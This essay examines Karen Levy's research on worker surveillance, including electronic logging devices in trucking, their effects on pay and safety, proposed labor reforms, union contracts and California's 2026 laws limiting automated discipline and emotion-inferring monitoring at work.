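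All but one of 19 recent state laws on consumer data exclude workers, according to Practice Source's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an account of research by the legal scholars Kim and Leavitt. In *Data Rights for Workers*, Kim and Leavitt argue that simply adding workers to these laws would achieve little, because legislators designed them for individual consumers who have no significant relationship with the business. Workers depend on the employer who collects their data, and they have a shared interest in how it is used. Kim and Leavitt's legal argument is close to what Levy and Barocas say about shops.

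The strongest evidence that data protection law can help workers comes from Europe. In 2023 the French regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for monitoring employees through their handheld scanners, Gelman and colleagues report. Amazon had introduced the scanners to handle goods and then used them to measure how fast people worked, so the fine also punished a reuse of data. A German regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping records on employees in Nuremberg, including details of their health and family problems. The records came to light only because the company had accidentally left them exposed on a network drive.

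Both fines concerned data about the workers themselves, where one would expect privacy law to work. They don't show that it would protect Rosa, whose employer counted other people. European law might help her a little more, since a schedule with her name on it is personal data even if the forecast used to make it is not.

French labor law could matter more to her. Breznitz and colleagues note that French employers must consult the works council, a body that represents employees, before they introduce new surveillance measures, and that failing to inform workers is a criminal offense. If the employer has to consult the council about customer sensors, the council could ask what the customer count is for and how it will affect its members' hours. It doesn't need to show that the sensors record those members.

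### Monitoring that workers can use

Workers can sometimes use the data to their own advantage. Truckers often wait for hours, unpaid, to be loaded or unloaded at warehouses. ELDs record where trucks are and for how long, so the data now also show at which warehouses drivers wait longest. Levy said in 2023 that truckers could use this information to negotiate better terms or to decide whether to accept a load. She called it a "nice silver lining" that doesn't redeem the ELD requirement as a whole.

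Data that let drivers watch warehouses and their customers are a good example of monitoring by the less powerful side. But a driver can use the data only if he can see them and is free to turn down a load. An employee whose company keeps the records and assigns the loads benefits much less.

Honest workers may also gain from monitoring that catches cheats. A trucker who keeps to the legal hours can lose business to one who falsifies a paper logbook, and might welcome a device that prevents the fraud. In a shop that pays commission, sensors could show which of two clerks actually helped a customer. Breznitz and colleagues hypothesize that some women might accept monitoring if it protected them from sexual harassment at work.

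These benefits show that monitoring can serve workers' interests, which Levy doesn't deny, but they are weaker evidence against the argument about employers' power. A device only needs to record hours to catch falsified ones. A law-abiding trucker gains nothing when his company adds a scorecard and a camera, and he usually has no say in that decision.

Heavy monitoring can also lead workers to organize. Employees at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island unionized in 2022, partly out of frustration with constant automated tracking of their productivity, according to Boston Review. Monitoring also contributed to organizing among Uber and Lyft drivers and Apple store staff.

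Most resistance is on a smaller scale. Fox and her co-authors (2024) studied Reddit posts and interviewed workers in a range of sectors. They found that workers complained to each other about monitoring or used technical tricks to get around it. They admired the workers' ingenuity but thought it also showed how poorly existing protections work.

### Whether more surveillance is inevitable

If monitoring depends on power, it should spread less where workers are stronger. The 2024 plan by Breznitz, Levy, Kenneth Lipartito and Amos Zehavi is based on this idea. They doubt that more surveillance and worse jobs are inevitable. They see decisions about which tools to build and use as political as well as technical, so the outcomes can vary by industry and country.

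The plan lists conditions that might affect whether workers resist. Workers may find it harder to object during a downturn, when layoffs are more likely. People in precarious, low-paid jobs may be less willing to resist than workers who are hard to replace. Professional culture may also matter. According to the plan, academics can still rally around academic freedom in a way that other professions can't. In a 2021 survey sponsored by a British union, union members were twice as likely as other workers to say that their employer had consulted them about new technology.

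The companies that make monitoring tools profit when monitoring spreads. They may lobby for favorable laws, and business in the United States spends far more on lobbying than organized labor does. Vendors may also persuade employers that everyone else is already buying the tools, so an employer might adopt one because of good marketing, without particularly wanting more control.

The document is a plan and reports no results. But its two cases, hotels and advanced mines, are well chosen to test the argument, because miners have much more bargaining power than hotel workers. If mining companies turned their safety wearables into productivity trackers as easily as trucking companies did with the ELD, bargaining power would explain less than Levy and her co-authors expect.

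## The policies Levy favours, and the case for regulating monitoring directly

If monitoring depends on employers' power, as Levy thinks, rules about devices can achieve only so much. In February 2023 she told Mechanical Dolphin that technology policy is "a limited way" of getting at economic or political reform. Her reasoning, the root-cause argument, has three steps:

- A problem has an economic, social or political cause.
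- Governments or companies adopt a technology to contain the problem and leave the cause alone.
- People then argue about the technology, and the reform that would deal with the cause doesn't happen.

In her summary of *Data Driven*, Levy calls such technology "digital duct tape", which may hold a system together for a while without repairing it. She sees the same pattern in education and criminal justice. She advises policymakers to ask whether a technology belongs at the center of a policy or is a sign that they need broader reform.

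### Why truckers drive tired

Trucking companies generally pay long-haul drivers by the mile, so drivers aren't paid for time spent waiting at warehouses, sitting in traffic or taking legally required breaks. Truckers also have no right to the overtime pay that the federal Fair Labor Standards Act gives most workers.

Levy told PBS in May 2024 that truckers made about $47,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 in 1980 in today's money. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 ended price controls on freight and let almost anyone enter the business, and many drivers' wages then fell steeply, according to the trucker Gord Magill's review of *Data Driven* (*Panopticons of the Interstate*, American Affairs, spring 2023). Levy, following the economist Michael Belzer, argues that this deregulation led the government to add rules on overwork and fatigue. Proposals for electronic logs date back to 1988.

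Federal rules generally allow 11 hours of driving within 14 hours of starting work. Suppose a company pays a driver named Dan 60 cents a mile to take a load 550 miles, and a warehouse keeps him waiting for five hours first.

| Dan's day (invented numbers, ignoring short breaks) | Hours from start to finish | Miles | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait, 10 hours at 55 mph | 10 | 550 | $330 |
| Five-hour wait, 10 hours at 55 mph, false entry in a paper log | 15 | 550 | $330 |
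| Five-hour wait, 9 hours at 55 mph, ELD | 14 | 495 | $297 |
| Five-hour wait, 9 hours at about 61 mph, ELD | 14 | 550 | $330 |

The ELD stops Dan from driving in the fifteenth hour, as regulators intended. But he still loses $33 because of the warehouse's delay, unless he drives faster. If the company paid him by the hour, including the wait, he would gain nothing by speeding, and the company would have a reason to complain to the warehouse.

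Even with hourly pay, however, drivers would need a limit on their hours. Overtime pay would give Dan a reason to want a longer week, though it would also make that week more expensive for his employer. Someone would still have to record his hours, so better pay would reduce the pressure on drivers but not fully replace the log.

### Whether ELDs made the roads safer

Levy told PBS that the statistics show, at best, that the surveillance doesn't help with safety. She said deaths in truck-related crashes reached a 30-year high in the year after the ELD mandate. According to Sun's December 2022 review, *Data Driven ft. Karen Levy*, she adds in the book that overall vehicle deaths fell that year.

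This rise can't show that ELDs caused any deaths, because the total also depends on how many miles trucks drove, the weather and what other motorists did. A busy year for freight could explain the rise even though other deaths fell, since it would put more trucks on the road without adding many cars.

A study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller is better evidence because it compared the mandate's effects on firms of different sizes. Large firms were more likely to have electronic logs already, so the mandate changed more for small ones, whereas a general increase in traffic would have affected both. As Sun summarizes the findings, drivers complied better with the hours rules, but there was no evidence that safety improved. Violations fell most at small firms, yet crashes at those firms went up.

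The study supports Levy's claim that the mandate did not improve safety as promised. It gives less support to the claim that ELDs made the roads more dangerous overall, because the increase in crashes Sun reports was among small firms.

Levy gives two reasons why ELDs might backfire. One is that drivers have less flexibility, as in Dan's case. Ari Waldman retells an exchange from the book in his 2023 review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Managers messaged a sleeping driver repeatedly for 90 minutes because the system showed he still had legal hours left, using a limit meant to make him rest as a reason to tell him to drive. He replied that he couldn't drive in a bad storm, and a manager answered that the Weather Channel showed only a small rain shower.

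The other is the loss of experienced drivers who quit over the monitoring, though it isn't clear how many did. According to American Affairs, a House resolution proposed in late 2018 called for a study of how many drivers had left because of ELDs, but it died in committee.

Levy also mentions that the government relaxed some timekeeping rules during the pandemic and accidents didn't increase. She acknowledges that fewer cars were on the road, so this is weak evidence either way.

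### What Levy would do instead

Levy's main proposal is to pay truckers for all the hours they work, including time spent waiting and loading. She also supports:

- ending truckers' exemption from overtime
- more places to park, so that tired drivers can stop safely
- bathrooms that drivers can use, and a guarantee of time to use them

Levy told PBS that the government subsidizes driver training but does little to keep drivers in the job, even though about 90 percent leave each year. She would rather make the job worth staying in. This might raise shipping prices, but she thinks that would be a fair exchange.

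In the same interview she said that members of both parties had introduced a bill to end the overtime exemption, and that the federal regulator had begun working on parking and bathrooms. Large trucking companies oppose the bill, and she had no "great prediction" about whether it would pass.

This history complicates the last step of the root-cause argument. Levy told Mechanical Dolphin that 25 years of debate about electronic logging was "almost a sideshow" that helped people avoid the question of pay. Yet by her own account, policymakers in Washington began to recognize the real causes of fatigue only after the mandate was in place, so the debate didn't permanently keep pay off the agenda. Trucking companies would also resist higher labor costs even if nobody had ever proposed an ELD, and their lobbying may explain the lack of reform just as well as distraction does.

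### Fair algorithms and unfair systems

Levy takes a similar view of AI regulation. In 2024 she welcomed the Biden administration's efforts to make AI systems more accountable and easier to audit. But she noted that some of the measures lacked the force of law, and she doubted that they were an adequate check on the economic power of large technology companies. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025.

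Levy credits Virginia Eubanks with the underlying point that a government can build an algorithm to decide who gets scarce housing, and researchers can work to make it fair, but there will still be too little housing. Levy compared this to "moving the deck chairs around".

The same reasoning applies to hiring. A company might remove every bias from its hiring software, but its managers could still underpay or fail to promote the people the software selects. The software also can't help people who never got the education the job requires. Fair software still matters to applicants whom biased software would have rejected, and Levy calls fair algorithms "essential", but she objects to treating them as a substitute for other reforms.

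### Objections from a trucker and from employers

Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Waldman agrees that policymakers treated the symptom and should have required pay for work rather than for miles. Sun praises Levy for studying technology that workers already have to deal with rather than speculating about the future.

In American Affairs, Magill accepts most of Levy's account but thinks she explains too narrowly why drivers push themselves so hard to get around the rules. She writes mainly about money and working relationships, but he writes that drivers also do it to get home sooner, to keep a date or because they object to control on principle. If he is right, better pay would remove only some of the reasons to break the rules. He also objects to her emphasis on truckers' masculinity, because he associates masculinity with independence and thinks her own evidence shows how little independence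 drivers have left.

Magill wants less technology as well as better treatment. A truckers' association challenged the ELD mandate in court and lost. It had argued that a device in the cab where a driver lives for weeks violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. According to Sun, Levy warns that drivers who find ways to exceed their legal hours are helping the companies that exploit them.

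Employers have reasons to monitor that don't depend on how they pay. A company that sends a driver out in an 80,000-pound truck has good reason to want to know whether he is falling asleep. Software can also find patterns that people miss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a bill on automated decisions, says these systems offer efficiency and scale far beyond human abilities, but warns that relying on them without proper oversight is hazardous.

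Levy's preferred reform might even increase monitoring. A company that pays Dan by the mile loses little in wages when he stops for a long lunch. If it paid him by the hour, it would be paying for that time and might want to know how long he took. Workers could end up with more cameras as well as fairer pay, though they would probably still be better off.

Levy's remedy is also less obvious for salaried workers. The employer of Ana, the account manager in the earlier example, can hold her low productivity score against her, and in most US jobs it can dismiss her without giving a good reason. Pay for unpaid hours wouldn't solve that problem, so a root-cause reform for office workers would have to deal with dismissal instead.

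### Doing both at once

In *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers*, a policy agenda published in July 2025 by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a nonprofit that campaigns for workers' rights, Tung, Sonn and colleagues propose such a reform. They argue that lawmakers should regulate monitoring directly and fix older gaps in employment law at the same time.

Their proposals on employment law include allowing dismissal only for just cause, paying workers for all working time, and strengthening health and safety standards. New York City already has a just-cause law for fast-food workers. Some cities and states also have "fair workweek" laws, which require shops and restaurants to compensate workers for last-minute schedule changes. Rosa, the clerk in the earlier example, would get some pay for her cancelled hours under such a law.

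For monitoring itself, they favor outright bans on specific practices. Among other things, employers could not:

- set wages using certain data about individual workers
- discipline workers using software that adds up small periods of inactivity
- discipline workers because of how they rank against each other in real time
- discipline workers because of video recorded in their homes

They prefer bans to rules that allow a practice when it is "strictly necessary", because workers can more easily tell when an employer has broken a ban. They also don't trust human review on its own, since a manager on the company's payroll may simply approve whatever the software recommends.

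Tung and colleagues come close to Levy's argument when they warn lawmakers not to "declare victory and move on" after passing measures on bias, privacy and disclosure. But they give direct regulation a larger role. Levy considers it useful as long as it doesn't overshadow labor reform, while they think workers need both.

A good reason to want both is that monitoring itself sometimes causes the harm. A worker whose employer films her at home or analyzes her facial expressions can have a legitimate complaint even if she is well paid and secure in her job.

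### California's 2026 laws

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One adds information about AI to the notices employers must give before mass layoffs. The other three concern monitoring and automated decisions, and none is in force yet.

The most important of these is SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the worker that it used the system and, on request, describe the data about her that the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation.

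Suppose Ana's employer wants to dismiss her because of her score. A careful reviewer would learn about the client she saved, find the score incomplete and have to disregard it. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the data that produced the score. A hurried reviewer might confirm that Ana sent only 20 emails and approve the dismissal, which is the kind of review Tung and colleagues worry about. The law also doesn't require just cause, so a manager who never looked at the score could still dismiss her for no good reason.

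SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal but not scheduling, so it would not help Rosa. It is also narrower than SB 7, a 2025 bill that also covered hiring and promotion. Newsom vetoed SB 7, partly because it would have imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. Earlier drafts of SB 947 would have let workers sue and obtain a year of their own data. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

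AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), the ban doesn't prevent employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". Under that exception, a trucking company could argue that a device that reads drivers' brain waves remains legal because it is there to detect fatigue.

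AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms and generally lets workers leave tracking devices outside. Employers may still check when someone enters and leaves, according to CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). An earlier version also protected break rooms, locker rooms and cafeterias, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* shows. The law sets no start date, so the usual January 1 date should apply.

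The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The rules will mean some work for employers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, advises them to list every system that scores, ranks, schedules or evaluates workers and to document each human review. The list may be one of the law's more useful effects, since some companies may never have made one.

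In an interview for Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said there was much more to do.

The laws deal mostly with technology and leave employers' wider power over pay, hours and dismissal largely intact, as one would expect from the root-cause argument. But there is little sign that they displaced other reforms. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four laws, also supported a law that Newsom had signed earlier in September to combat monopolies that drive down wages. In California, at least, the same unions could pursue both kinds of reform at once.

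### Union contracts

Unions can also negotiate over pay and monitoring in the same contract. Tung and colleagues consider this the most effective approach so far. They report that unions in nursing, hotels, trucking and other industries have won contract terms that require employers to negotiate before introducing new technology. A contract can also suit a particular workplace better than a state law, and SB 947 lets a union waive the law if its contract protects workers from algorithmic management.

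*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, surveys union members about their experience of such terms. It covers only union members, so it can't show how they would have fared without a union. Unions that win these terms may also be stronger in other ways, so it would be hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from the terms themselves.

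The larger difficulty is that most workers have no union to negotiate for them. Magill puts union membership among truckers at only 5 percent, so nearly all the drivers Levy studied could get protection only from the law or from an employer's voluntary decision.
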